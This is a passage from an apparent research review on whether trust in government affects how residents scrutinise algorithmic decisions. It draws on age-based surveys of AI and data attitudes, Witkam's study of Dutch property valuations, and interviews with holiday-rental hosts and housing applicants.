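Other results suggest that AI itself worries people, whatever they think of the government. About 52 per cent of respondents thought a public agency would use their personal data only for legitimate purposes, but 32 per cent were confident that agencies using AI would protect personal information. The comparison is imperfect because the second question also covers access by outsiders, such as hackers, which even an honest agency may fail to prevent. Older people are also more sceptical of government AI, although they trust government no less than younger people do, so differences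 in trust cannot easily explain their scepticism.

### Suspicion of technology

Claim 2 from the Amsterdam interviews linked scrutiny to suspicion of technology in general. To test it, researchers would have to measure suspicion of technology separately from trust in the authority. Two large surveys measured both separately, but neither measured scrutiny.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Average support was high in all seven countries, and higher among people who saw AI as a risk to society and among those who answered three factual questions about AI correctly. Support did not vary significantly with trust in government.

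Trust might have two effects that cancel out. People who trust the government may be happy to let it regulate AI, while people who distrust it may want rules that stop it from misusing AI. The question did not specify whose AI needed regulating, so both groups could agree with the statement while thinking of different targets for regulation.

The survey also contained an experiment in which people chose between pairs of imaginary regulations. The regulations differed in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, who would write them, and whether they would be national or international. People chose regulations aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often. The preference was stronger among those who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally. This is the best evidence here that people who are suspicious of technology tend to want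 more oversight of it, though the experiment didn't measure whether they would check AI themselves.

General attitudes to science and technology also seem to matter more than confidence in government. *Conditional Values*, a preprint by Flanders and Nungsari (2026), used provisional data from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study, on 40,960 respondents in 24 countries. Of these, 33,803 gave an opinion on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict that opinion from the rest of the questionnaire.

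The best predictor of whether people think AI is good or bad was whether they think science and technology make the world better. This question was among the ten most useful in at least one test in every country. Given one person who thinks AI is good and one who thinks it is bad, the model distinguished them correctly about 77 per cent of the time. Without the question about science and technology, the figure fell to about 75 per cent. The small drop suggests that other answers contained much of the same information.

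Confidence in government was less consistently linked to opinions of AI. After adjustment for other answers, having more confidence in government than one's compatriots was sometimes associated with a worse opinion of AI. Flanders and Nungsari suggest that people who trust institutions may welcome AI because they expect those institutions to control it, while people who distrust officials may welcome it as a replacement for them. For example, a driver who suspects that parking inspectors let their friends off might prefer a camera. The survey could not test this explanation because it had no question about whether people wanted AI to replace anyone.

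Suspicion of technology therefore seems separate from distrust of government, as claim 2 assumes. Neither survey shows that people who are suspicious of technology examine the systems that affect them. Bram, for example, did not check his own fine, though he would probably have told a pollster that AI needs regulating.

### Cause and behaviour

A survey that questions people once can show that two attitudes are correlated but not which came first. A resident who trusts the city may be more willing to object, or may have come to trust it after winning an objection. In the political trust meta-analysis, 77 per cent of the data came from such one-off comparisons, 17 per cent from studies that followed the same people over time, and 6 per cent from experiments.

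Studies that follow the same people over time can give different results from studies that compare different people. In some research described in the meta-analysis, people with more trust had different policy preferences from people with less, but an individual's preferences did not change when that person's trust did. If the same is true of scrutiny, a city could raise residents' trust without affecting how many of them check its decisions.

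Trust can also change quickly when a new party takes power. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked Americans whether they trusted information from federal agencies at least a moderate amount. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share who did rose from 26 to 49 per cent among Republicans and fell from 72 to 41 per cent among Democrats. If Democrats had requested more government documents than Republicans in both years, a 2024 survey would have linked trust with more requests and a 2026 survey would have linked it with fewer, even if nobody had changed how often they requested documents.

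The other gap is in research on behaviour. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys, and 21 dealt with public administration. Their search covered work on perceptions, opinions, attitudes and trust, so it could easily have missed research on complaints or appeals. Even so, the size of this literature shows that much more effort has gone into studying what people think of AI than what they do about it.

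Official records could fill part of the gap. Amsterdam's parking service has an online interface where drivers can see the data in their case and appeal, according to Alfrink and colleagues. If drivers consented, researchers could match their visits to the interface with their answers to a survey on trust, and see who looked at the evidence as well as who objected. Counting only appeals that reach a ruling would miss some people who objected, because the city's legal staff phone residents who have started an appeal, look for another solution and offer to let them withdraw.

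## Age and willingness to share data with government

The Amsterdam officials thought that suspicion of technology was partly generational, and said, for example, that younger people are more careful about sharing their data. In recent surveys, young people in the Netherlands do more than older people to limit what websites and apps learn about them, which partly supports the officials' example. But older people are more cautious on several other measures. They worry more about data misuse, expect less benefit from AI and are more sceptical of government agencies that use it.

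These surveys cover attitudes and privacy habits, so they are relevant to scrutiny only if people who are careful with their data are also more likely to check official decisions.

### Worry about data and who receives it

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned an online survey of 4,947 adults in July and August 2024 for its report *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024). When respondents picked the greatest risks of data use from a list, the most common choices were hacking and theft (57 per cent), the sale of data for profit (54 per cent) and surveillance (33 per cent). People aged 55 and over tended to be the most concerned about every risk except damage to the environment, which worried 16 per cent of those under 35 and 7 per cent of the oldest group.

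Younger people were also more likely to feel in control of who uses their data, and to think that organisations are held accountable for misusing it. These differences remained after DSIT adjusted for other characteristics, such as social class and ethnicity. Believing that organisations are held accountable could make young people less watchful or more willing to complain.

The online sample may understate how wary older people are, because it misses those who rarely use the internet. DSIT interviewed 200 people with very few digital skills by telephone, many of them over 75. In this group, 25 per cent trusted the government to keep their data safe, compared with 48 per cent of the online sample. But only 76 of the 200 answered that question, and people may answer differently on the phone.

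DSIT also ran an experiment in which respondents chose between pairs of imaginary data-sharing schemes. The organisations involved accounted for more than 70 per cent of the influence on people's choices, the safeguards for 15 per cent and the purpose for 12 per cent. Schemes were more popular if they involved the National Health Service or local authorities, and less popular if they involved big technology companies. Respondents had to pick one scheme from each pair, so the experiment cannot show how many would have refused both.

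In a separate survey of 30,698 UK adults, DSIT (2026) found that 60 per cent trusted government departments at least a fair amount to keep personal data safe, compared with 35 per cent for big technology companies and 18 per cent for social media companies. Trust therefore varies with the recipient, but the results combine all ages, so they don't show whether the recipient matters more to young people. They do suggest that calling someone "careful about sharing data" is too vague unless the recipient is specified, since a student who won't share her location with a shopping app may not mind the city knowing where she parks.

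Low trust in government also seems an unlikely reason for young Dutch people to hold back data. The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) reports that 38 per cent of people aged 18 to 29 trust their national government, compared with 43 per cent of those aged 50 and over, but the Netherlands and the UK are among the few countries where young people are more trusting than older people.

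### Confidence in government AI

In an OECD survey, 24 per cent of people aged 18 to 29 were not confident that government agencies using AI would achieve any of the six outcomes it asked about, compared with 41 per cent of those aged 50 and over. Yet the share with very positive views hardly varied with age.

Part of the 17-point gap probably comes from older people who have no opinion, since the OECD counts them among the sceptics. In DSIT's 2024 survey, 34 per cent of people aged 55 and over did not know whether public services use AI, against 12 per cent of those under 35. Education and familiarity with AI may also explain part of the gap. The OECD found that people with less education were more sceptical, and that older people tended to know less about AI.

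Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks more direct questions. The table combines results from its surveys of 3,308 adults in August 2025 (ONS, 2025) and 3,510 adults in June 2026 (ONS, 2026).

| Share of each age group, per cent | 16–29 | 30–49 | 50–69 | 70+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the government to use AI for some of its tasks (2025) | 27 | 38 | 25 | 25 |
| Agree that AI will benefit them (2025) | 49 | 48 | 36 | 26 |
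| Neither agree nor disagree that AI will benefit them (2025) | 27 | 34 | 46 | 53 |
| Agree that AI will benefit them (2026) | 47 | 45 | 28 | 16 |
| Would trust AI with medical diagnosis and treatment decisions (2026) | 13 | 17 | 21 | 29 |

Trust in the government's use of AI is highest in middle age. Adults under 30 trust it about as little as those over 70, even though they are much more likely to expect AI to benefit them. Comparing only these two groups would therefore miss the relationship between age and trust.

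The usual pattern reverses for medical decisions, where the oldest people are the most willing to trust AI. This fits Biały and colleagues' conclusion that the effects of personal characteristics such as age depend on the social context and the kind of AI. In June 2026, 38 per cent of people thought AI had more risks than benefits, and this share did not differ by age. Young people seem to see as many dangers in AI as older people do, but to expect more benefits from it.

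Few people of any age are keen on the uses closest to Amsterdam's. In 2025, 24 per cent of British adults were comfortable with AI issuing penalties and warnings for driving offences. In 2026, only 4 per cent would trust AI with government decision-making.

### What people do to protect their data

The best support for the officials' example comes from Statistics Netherlands (CBS), the national statistics office, which surveyed about 6,500 people aged 12 and over. CBS's *More people actively protecting their personal data online in 2023* (2024) reports that 78 per cent restricted access to their location and 70 per cent to their social media profile. *More Dutch protect personal data* (2024), an article about the same survey in the trade publication PONT Data&Privacy, reports that young people did more to protect their data than older people.

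Older people may take fewer precautions because they give away less data in the first place, so the difference need not come from suspicion. Only people with a social media profile can restrict access to it, and people without a smartphone have fewer location requests to refuse. In the UK, DSIT found that 98 per cent of adults under 65 had a smartphone, compared with 80 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

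Young people vary in how carefully they protect themselves online. *CBS Releases Breakdown of Online Security Habits in the Netherlands*, a Particle.news summary of CBS figures, reports that people aged 25 to 45 were among the most likely to take security measures such as using long passwords. Those over 65 more often said they did not know how, while those aged 15 to 25 were the most likely to skip such measures because they were not motivated or saw no need. Proton VPN, which sells privacy software, reported that 24 per cent of Dutch people aged 18 to 24 avoid sharing data online but 37 per cent do nothing to protect themselves.

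Most of these precautions are also aimed at companies. A driver can switch off location sharing on a phone but cannot stop a parking camera from reading a number plate. In the CBS survey, withholding data was far more common than following up on what had happened to it. The habits closest to scrutiny were reading privacy statements, which 44 per cent of people did, and making sure that an organisation had deleted their data, which only 14 per cent did.

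### Generation or stage of life

Even if young people were more cautious about sharing data in every survey, they might become less cautious as they got older, so the difference would not necessarily be generational. Researchers distinguish age effects, which come with a stage of life; cohort (or generational) effects, which are lasting differences between people born at different times; and period effects, which come from events around the time of a survey, such as a large data leak.

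The difficulty in separating them is arithmetical:

birth year = survey year − age.

Everyone in a single survey answers in the same year, so a 25-year-old respondent was always born later than a 65-year-old. The data therefore can't separate the effect of age from the effect of birth year.

Suppose a city surveys its residents in 2025 and finds that 40 per cent of 25-year-olds are comfortable sharing data with it, compared with 45 per cent of 35-year-olds and 60 per cent of 65-year-olds. People might grow more comfortable as they age, with the share rising by half a percentage point a year. Or the share might be half a point lower for each successive birth year and stay fixed for life. Both explanations fit the survey, but the share among people who were 25 in 2025 would rise to 45 per cent by 2035 under the first and stay at 40 per cent under the second.

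| Age | Comfortable in 2025 | 2035, age effect only | 2035, cohort effect only | 2035, age effect and a 5-point fall for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40% | 40% | 35% | 35% |
| 35 | 45% | 45% | 40% | 40% |
| 65 | 60% | 60% | 55% | 55% |

A second survey might not settle whether the difference is due to age or generation. If the city found 35, 40 and 55 per cent in 2035, the figures would fit a generational difference, but they would also fit an age effect combined with an event that made everyone warier, as in the last column. More surveys would not help if the event's influence kept growing at the same rate.

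Following the same people for ten years has the same problem, because they age one year with each calendar year. To separate a steady trend into age, period and cohort effects, researchers have to assume something they cannot learn from the data, such as that there was no period effect. Sudden breaks are easier to interpret. If people born after 1995 differed sharply from those born just before, and the difference persisted in later surveys, a cohort effect would be the natural explanation.

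The age gap in trust has recently narrowed too fast for ageing or generational differences to explain easily. In 18 countries with comparable data, the OECD found that 37 per cent of people aged 18 to 29 trusted their national government in 2021, compared with 47 per cent of those aged 50 and over. By 2025 the figures were 42 and 44 per cent, so the gap had shrunk from ten points to two.

By then, newcomers made up only about a third of the younger group. If the rest had still trusted the government at the 2021 rate of 37 per cent, about 52 per cent of the newcomers would have had to trust it to bring the average up to 42 per cent. It seems more likely that events raised trust among young people generally. Those events may have been national, since Transparency International New Zealand's *Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions* notes that the gap widened in five countries, including Denmark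 and Sweden.

The ONS figures changed even faster. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the share of people aged 70 and over who expected AI to benefit them fell from 26 to 16 per cent, while the share of those under 30 barely changed. Few people changed age group in those ten months, though sampling error may account for some of the fall. An official comparing young and old would see a wider gap in 2026 than in 2025, and might mistake the effect of recent news for a difference between generations.

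### From guarding data to checking decisions

The officials' example also depends on a connection between withholding data and scrutinising a system. This is plausible, because a person who reads privacy statements has practice with official text and may be more willing to open a letter about a fine. But refusing to share data resembles what Hirschman called exit, because it lets people avoid an organisation without arguing with it, whereas objecting is what he called voice. Someone used to solving problems by changing a setting may have little patience for an objection procedure that takes six weeks and has to be done by post.

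The privacy and AI surveys described here did not record who objected to official decisions. Complaint records broken down by age would be more direct evidence, but would need careful interpretation because age is tied to several other things that affect whether people complain.

Digital skill varies with age and may affect how often people scrutinise algorithms online. In DSIT's 2026 survey, about nine in ten adults under 45 said they could complete most digital tasks without difficulty, but only 13 per cent of those aged 85 and over did. If younger drivers looked at Amsterdam's online evidence for parking fines more often than older drivers, they might be more suspicious, or they might find the website easier to use. Records of objections sent by post could show more scrutiny from older drivers.

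People also need contact with an authority before they have a decision to dispute. DSIT found that 66 per cent of people aged 16 to 19 had used a government digital service in the past year. Use was highest, at 88 per cent, among people around 40, and fell to 32 per cent among those aged 85 and over. *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* found that people who had contact with local services were more aware of public algorithms. A middle-aged resident could therefore appear more inquisitive than a teenager simply because they deal with the state more.

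Experience of public services may also change what people expect from a complaint. The OECD's *Day-to-day interactions with public institutions and their implications for trust* (2026) reports that about four in ten people think public services are likely to respond to new ideas and complaints. On average, people who had used an administrative service in the past year viewed everyday dealings with government more positively. If they also expect more from complaints, the age groups that use services most may be the most hopeful that an objection will get a response.

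Having a low income could make residents more or less likely to check a fine. A €100 fine matters more to someone who is short of money, so they have more reason to check it. But the OECD found that 35 per cent of people with financial worries trusted the national government, compared with 53 per cent of those without. People with financial worries may also have less time to spare or be less able to risk a court fee.

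Older residents can file more objections than younger ones because more of them own homes. Suppose that 200 of a city's 1,000 younger residents and 700 of its 1,000 older residents own their homes, and that 5 per cent of owners in each group object to their property tax valuation. The city would receive 10 objections from younger residents and 35 from older ones. Young and old owners would be equally likely to object, but officials might think that older people were more than three times as likely to challenge the software. To find out whether age matters, researchers would have to compare people who had received the same kind of decision, and also measure their digital skills and income.

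## Dutch homeowners and computer-assisted property valuations

Every year, Dutch municipalities send each homeowner a letter with an estimate of their home's value and a tax bill. Because all owners get the same kind of decision, researchers can compare those who check it with those who don't. Witkam did this in her Leiden dissertation, using a survey, focus groups and interviews. She mainly asked whether open government makes residents more trusting, but also whether they had looked anything up, contacted the municipality or objected.

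At the time, Witkam was a legal adviser at the Netherlands Council for Real Estate Assessment, which supervises municipal valuations. The council let her spend part of her working time on the research and added her questions to its survey of municipalities, which helps explain why almost all of them answered. The council also has an interest in people trusting valuations, although many of her findings give little support to the idea that publishing more information would win residents over.

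### How municipalities value homes

Dutch municipalities set about 9.3 million property values in 2023 using automated valuation models, which compare each home with others sold in the same municipality. The models account for location and physical characteristics, and help an appraiser estimate what the home would have sold for on a set date. If the municipality's records include an extension that nobody built, the estimate will probably be too high. The owner may then pay too much tax, because the tax rises with the home's value, as Witkam explained in an interview with Leiden University (2024).

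Owners can look up the value of any home in the country on a free national website. They can also log in and download a valuation report, which lists what the municipality has recorded about their home and describes three comparable homes that sold recently. The Municipality of Leeuwarden's online guide, *Objecting to local taxes*, instructs owners to request this report first and to object within six weeks.

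A written objection can take up to ten months. Some municipalities also accept objections by telephone, which usually take between a day and three weeks. A successful reduction may not last, because the law requires municipalities to set each year's value independently of the last. Lily, one of Witkam's focus-group participants (all names are pseudonyms), won a reduction in 2018, but the value quickly rose again and she felt she had objected in vain. An owner like Lily may expect the municipality to correct an error and still see little point in objecting again.

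### Measured and perceived openness

In the spring of 2021, 2,928 homeowners completed Witkam's survey. They rated nine statements about how their municipality handles valuations, including whether it is expert, does its best to help residents and is honest. She averaged the answers into a trust score from 1 to 5. The mean was 2.63, slightly below the midpoint. The score measures trust in the municipality's handling of valuations rather than trust in government in general.

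A separate survey covered what municipalities offered residents. Witkam gave each municipality up to 24 points for publishing information, answering questions, and letting people see their data and take part, for example by correcting records before the valuation. The 350 municipalities scored between 3.75 and 17.25. She then matched each homeowner's answers to their municipality's score.

The correlation between this measured openness and trust was only 0.05. But when Witkam asked homeowners how open they thought their municipality was, their answers had a correlation of 0.73 with trust. Perceived openness was almost uncorrelated with measured openness (0.04).

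Witkam also ran two sets of regressions, adding factors at each step. The table shows how much of the variation in homeowners' trust each regression accounted for.

| Factors in the regression | With measured openness | With perceived openness |
|---|---|---|
| Openness alone | 0.2% | 57% |
| Plus age, education, income, occupation and political preference | 10% | 59% |
| Plus the further factors described below | 25.3% | 81% |

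Both sets also included interest in property valuation and self-rated knowledge of it. The first set added the kind of contact people had had with the municipality, while the second added people's general view of government and their opinion of how well the municipality valued property.

The figure of 81 per cent is less impressive than it looks because one of the nine trust statements, that the municipality carries out its task well, is nearly the same as the question about performance. People annoyed about their tax bill may also give low marks to everything. These results therefore can't show that people trust a municipality because it seems open.

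People who rated their municipality as competent also tended to rate it as well-meaning (the correlation was 0.78). If the two usually go together, there may be few residents who doubt a decision but trust the authority to correct it, and those residents have the most reason to check. But none of the nine statements was directly about whether the municipality corrects its mistakes.

Age made little difference to trust. People over 65 trusted their municipality slightly more than those aged 45 to 65, and in a simple comparison those under 45 did not differ significantly from either group. In the fullest regression with measured openness, people under 45 and people over 65 both scored roughly a tenth of a point higher on trust than those aged 45 to 65.

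### Who looked for information and who made contact

Fewer than half of the homeowners had downloaded their valuation report. According to Witkam, those who had consulted it trusted the municipality less than those who had not. People who had visited the municipal website also trusted the municipality less than those who had never visited it, and those who had visited several times trusted it less than those who had visited once. These comparisons are based on what people did to inform themselves, so they are closer to scrutiny than most survey evidence. They fit the prediction that people who trust an authority feel less need to check its decisions.

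People who were more interested in property valuation tended to trust the municipality less (a correlation of −0.22), while those who said they knew more about valuation tended to trust the municipality slightly more (0.16). An owner may become interested in valuations after receiving one that seems wrong, but in the focus groups, the few people who bought sales data from the land registry or studied advertisements for homes did so mainly because property interested them. Someone who reads a valuation report is therefore not necessarily suspicious of it.

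Almost a third of the homeowners had contacted the municipality with a question or an objection, and on average they trusted it less than those who had not. Witkam's regression figures imply that trust was about two-thirds of a point lower on the five-point scale among people who had used a written procedure, and about half a point lower among those who had only asked a question or had objected by telephone.

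The gap was largest, at about nine-tenths of a point, for people who had used a legal representative. This route is common, since outside agencies handled 51 per cent of requests for a lower valuation in 2021 (DutchNews.nl, 2023). An agency can check a valuation for a client who has read nothing about it, so a count of objections may overstate how much residents check decisions themselves.

### What the focus groups added

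In the summer of 2022, Witkam invited survey respondents to five discussions in The Hague and Leiden, and 26 people came. Every group included people with high trust and people with low trust, and about a third of the participants had recently contacted the municipality about their valuation.

Bert, a trusting resident, did not check his valuation. He found the tax low, saw "no reason to doubt that it is right" and had not known that he could look anything up. Residents like Bert accept the decision without reading the explanation, so their acceptance is weak evidence of the explanation's quality.

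Philip also stopped looking, but he did so because he could afford the bill and felt more lost the further he looked. It still bothered him, because he felt his relationship with the government was at stake. Witkam found that some people with little trust choose not to search because they do not expect to find a satisfying answer, sometimes after earlier disappointments.

Nina objected to her valuation, studied the homes that the municipality had compared with hers and wanted to know exactly how it had calculated the value. Witkam reports that this wish to check and recalculate was especially common among people with little trust. But discussions among 26 people cannot show how many distrustful homeowners behave like Nina and how many like Philip. The discussions also probably underrepresented people who have given up on the municipality, because taking part meant travelling to a university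 building and talking about it for 90 minutes.

The groups offer little support for the Amsterdam officials' claim that a lack of trust leads residents to reject explanations. Witkam heard no examples of people ignoring information because they already distrusted it. Philip expected the information to be unhelpful, which is different from expecting it to be false. Witkam suggests that distrust of information may matter more in other areas, because homeowners can check much of what the municipality tells them against what they know about their own homes.

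### Why information goes unused

Some people wanted information but did not get it. Hugo said the exact calculation sounded very interesting and he could probably get it by calling the municipality, but he had not called. Julian found downloading the valuation report a hassle and asked why the municipality did not send it with the decision. Bas thought everything was online but had no time to look for it.

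Witkam describes many residents as passive recipients of information. Municipalities assume that anyone who is curious or suspicious will look for the material they publish, while residents expect the municipality to bring it to them. Hugo thought the municipality was failing to be transparent, even though he believed he could get the answer with one telephone call. This helps explain why perceived openness was so weakly related to what municipalities offered.

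Participants also differed in what they wanted to know. Margot wanted to hear what the municipality spent her taxes on, while Hans wanted to know how it had decided on the value. When they talked about transparency, most people meant the data about their own home and how those data affected the result. They were interested in the general method only as far as it explained their own case, so a public description of the valuation model would probably not satisfy them.

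Some people spotted errors but kept quiet because the errors saved them money. Maeven had reported a renovation, but the municipality had not included it in the value. When she wondered whether to point this out, two other participants told her not to, and a third said he kept his own recorded floor area low in the same way. These owners had checked their records, but they would not appear in any count of objections.

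### Why information disappoints

The information sometimes made people who did look at it more suspicious. Nina told the municipality every year that the photograph in her file showed the wrong house, but it kept using the same one. She began to wonder whether the comparison homes were also the wrong ones. Rover discovered that the municipality had valued his house at €390,000 and the mirror-image house next door at €299,000. There may have been a good reason for the difference, but he did not know of one, so he wondered whether a city councillor had lived next door.

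The three comparison homes in the valuation report particularly confused homeowners. Julian asked whether the municipality had picked the three most expensive sales, and Freddie wondered whether it chose them by lottery or whether a computer just produced some numbers. The report explains in small print that the municipality selects a few sales as illustrations, but people tended to overlook this. The word "appraisal" also misled them, because they pictured a person walking through the house when a computer had made the comparison.

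Other participants were disappointed because they could not reproduce the result. Nina said she could accept the amount if the municipality showed her how it was calculated, but otherwise it seemed random to her. Witkam calls this a need for "grip", meaning the ability to understand and check a decision in detail. This need is hard to meet because an owner who is shown three sales cannot repeat what the model did with many more. Even a fuller explanation would not satisfy everyone. Lovis remarked that a decision can be clear and still be unjust, which is a complaint about its justification.

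Witkam suggests that low trust and unsatisfying information may form a vicious circle. An owner who doubts the valuation looks for details, finds an error or something confusing, trusts the municipality less and wants still more detail. This would explain why people who visited the website repeatedly had less trust than those who visited once. But the same pattern would appear if the most distrustful people visited more often and their visits did not change their trust. Trusting owners who never open the report do not find errors such as a wrong photograph, so they have no reason to lose their trust.

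### The wish to deal with a person

Digital services have given residents more ways to see their data and contact the municipality, but Witkam found that they had not made the municipality seem more open. She calls this the "digi-paradox". Participants tended to assume that no human was involved in an automated process, although many officials work on valuations in the background. Philip complained about letters, digitisation and a telephone line on which callers have to shout the name of their city. This distance made him wonder whether he was paying more than other people.

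Even participants who largely distrusted the municipality tended to speak well of officials they had met. Ella described an appraiser who walked through her home, asked good questions and said openly what he thought of each room. However, one good meeting rarely changed someone's view of the whole municipality. One participant praised an appraiser's expertise and had other good experiences, but still had very little trust because of changes to parking policy, unprofessional remarks by telephone staff and inadequate replies to objections.

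Participants liked simple online forms and quick access to data, so wanting to speak to a person did not mean they were suspicious of technology. They mostly complained that they had nobody to ask when something looked wrong, which is closer to a complaint about responsiveness. A municipality could keep its valuation model and still address much of this complaint by printing an appraiser's telephone number on the letter.

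Most participants thought officials meant well and blamed poor results on a lack of skill or capacity, or on the systems officials worked with. Only people with very little trust questioned the municipality's honesty. In the survey, however, homeowners gave their municipality almost identical average scores for goodwill (2.58) and competence (2.59). This may be because people think of an official they have met when they talk in a group, and of an anonymous institution when they fill in a questionnaire.

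### Whether low trust came before the contact

The survey asked about trust only once, after people had contacted the municipality, so it cannot show whether their level of trust preceded the contact or resulted from it. People who were very dissatisfied with the contact had an average trust score of 1.39, while those who were very satisfied averaged 3.49, well above the average for the whole sample. A bad experience could therefore account for much of the gap in trust between people who had made contact and people who had not, although distrustful people may also be harder to satisfy.

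Witkam interviewed 25 people who had objected to their valuations, 12 in writing and 13 by telephone. Slightly less than half of the written objectors said they had trusted the municipality beforehand. Only a third of the telephone objectors said they had little trust beforehand. People objected mainly because they wanted a lower value. Prior trust did not seem to be the main reason for objecting or for choosing one procedure over the other.

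Written and telephone objections affected trust differently. Nobody who objected in writing gained trust, even when the municipality lowered the value, and several lost trust. Mike received what he called a cold, standard rejection, and Victoria said it felt like dealing with "a robot". About half of those who objected by telephone reported a change in trust, usually an increase. The official handling Yasmin's case recalculated the value, told her she was right and changed it. Telephone objectors generally gained trust only if they were happy with both the result and the way officials had treated them.

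Given these accounts, the written procedure itself probably caused some of the distrust in the survey. The accounts are weaker evidence that telephone calls build trust, because all the written objectors came from one municipality and all the telephone objectors from a nearby tax authority that serves eight others. People also described their earlier trust in hindsight, and a rejection might have affected their memory of it. Because everyone interviewed had objected, the interviews cannot show whether trust affects who objects.

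### How the results compare with the two predictions

The survey supports the idea that trust replaces checking more clearly than the idea that trust encourages people to speak up. Homeowners who read the report, visited the website or contacted the municipality all had less trust on average than those who did not. Philip's case is the best evidence for the second idea, since he had doubts but gave up because he did not expect an answer.

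Both predictions could be right for different people, but average trust scores can hide the people who have given up on scrutinising valuations. Suppose there are 300 homeowners, with 100 at each of three trust scores. The report is read by 40 of those with a score of 1, 80 of those with a score of 2 and 20 of those with a score of 4. Readers then have an average trust score of 2.0, and non-readers about 2.6. A survey would correctly show that readers trust less on average, even though only half as many people in the least trusting group read the report as in the group with a score of 2. To detect this, researchers would have to compare how many people read the report at each level of trust.

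Witkam's recruitment method may also have affected the result. COVID-19 prevented her from approaching people in the street, so she recruited homeowners through municipal websites and flyers. A trusting owner who never visits the website could have found the survey only through a flyer, so people like Bert are probably under-represented. The sample was also older and better educated than the population. About 70 per cent of respondents were highly educated, compared with 31 per cent of Dutch people aged 15 to 75, and 41 per cent were over 65, compared with 23 per cent of Dutch adults. Many respondents found the valuation report confusing, even though they may be better than most people at reading one.

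Valuing homes is also a fairly mild use of algorithms. Every owner receives a valuation, so getting one does not imply wrongdoing, and an error usually costs the owner some extra tax. Homeowners also know their own homes well and can compare them with the neighbours'. People who claim welfare benefits depend much more on the authority, and Witkam warns that they may experience contact with it as an unequal negotiation over whether they will receive help. A homeowner can object to a valuation without risking the house, but a claimant who relies on the authority to pay the rent may be afraid to question its decisions.

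## Interviews with people who could be flagged or ranked by an algorithm

People accused by a city of breaking the law, or waiting for it to house them, have more at stake than homeowners with a tax bill. Researchers have asked such people what they would question about an algorithm or a decision, and why they might keep quiet. Participants mostly talked about what they would do or what they thought of a system, but some described real appeals and a few acted on what they had learned.

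### A letter about an illegal holiday rental

Amsterdam restricts holiday letting, and neighbours and rental platforms can report homes that seem to break the rules. In 2019 the city proposed software that would estimate the probability that each reported address was being rented illegally. Officials would use the estimate to decide whether to investigate. The pandemic delayed data collection, and the city had not deployed the system by January 2024.

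Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to short-term guests. Nine of the homes were in the Netherlands and seven in Spain. All the hosts had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers chose hosts with different levels of knowledge about AI, but did not try to vary their trust in government.

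Each host read an invented news item about the system, then a letter with their own name and address and the city's logo. In the letter, the city claimed to have found that their home was an illegal holiday rental. This was a first warning, but a later penalty could reach €21,750, and the host had six weeks to object by telephone. The letter also mentioned the AI system and linked to an algorithm register.

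Finally, the hosts saw an information sheet based on Amsterdam's register entry. It covered the system's purpose, data and method, and listed the factors that had raised their risk score. The street raised it most (+3.87), followed by whether the person who reported the home was anonymous (+2.5).

The accusation was hypothetical, so nobody risked a penalty or had to spend time on an objection. A few hosts said they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview, and some became concerned about the system only after reading the sheet. If the letter had arrived at home, fewer would probably have questioned the software.

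### What the hosts would contest

All the hosts first wanted to know why the system had picked them out. If they had broken the rules, they would accept the warning, provided the city showed them evidence. If they had rented out the home with a licence, they could produce the licence. Some hosts started to question the system itself, but only in the case where they had not rented out the home at all, because it is hard to prove that no guests ever stayed.

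The list of factors did not show hosts what they had done wrong. One host asked whether the city was saying that they had broken the law or only that they probably had, and added, "Don't give me these numbers." The city had given an explanation, but this host wanted a justification, with a rule and evidence that they had broken it. The host rejected the explanation because it was no use to them, whereas Amsterdam officials thought that a lack of trust could lead people to reject explanations.

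Hosts who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how the model worked, because they could not see how to use that information in an objection. Those who knew more also asked about bias and privacy. People with experience of AI fairness went further and questioned the weights and how developers had built the model. This pattern is tentative, because only two hosts worked on AI fairness and the researchers adjusted the boundaries between the knowledge groups based on the interviews.

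Whether interviewees would pay for legal advice depended on the size of the penalty and the effort involved. Many resented having to prove their innocence, and a few wanted compensation for the time they would lose if the system was wrong.

Hosts also thought it would be more realistic to challenge the software as a group. One said they would not immediately try to discredit the AI if nobody else in their social circle had received a letter, but that several recipients could form a consortium. Whether a host ignores the software or campaigns against it might therefore depend on how many of their acquaintances it has flagged, even if their trust in the city stays the same.

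### How the hosts saw the municipality

Some hosts assumed that a public body had made the right choices in developing the system. One said they "really assume" that officials are making sure the data are good. Some also expected a public body to handle false accusations diligently, and a few thought public systems were easier to contest than commercial ones. The hosts therefore expressed trust that the city would be accurate, which discourages checking, but also that it would respond to challenges, which encourages checking.

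Hosts who were suspicious of the municipality did not necessarily give up. A few described contesting a decision as a fight, partly because officials have more power and knowledge. Many wanted help from an independent third party, and one specified that this person should not have built the system. Yurrita and colleagues do not report that anyone would refuse to object because they distrusted the city. However, the hosts were educated and did not rely on the municipality for a home or an income.

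### Fear, dependence and wasted effort

In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) studied people who relied on public bodies for housing or land. In the Boston area, they interviewed six people who had sought or received housing assistance, as well as case managers, lawyers and housing authority staff. Near Chennai in India, they interviewed 20 land-deed applicants from Indigenous Irula communities, along with charity workers and officials. They asked about real applications and refusals, and did not show participants a letter or software. No algorithm was involved, so the study is about scrutiny of public decisions in general.

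One woman from El Salvador, living in the Boston area, did not want to appeal when the housing authority denied her priority for housing. She was grateful to live in the United States and did not want to "stir up trouble". She appealed with a case manager's help and won, but said she would not do it again. Winning should have shown her that the authority corrects its decisions, so a belief that objecting is futile cannot explain her reluctance to appeal again. She also did not describe the authority as dishonest or incompetent.

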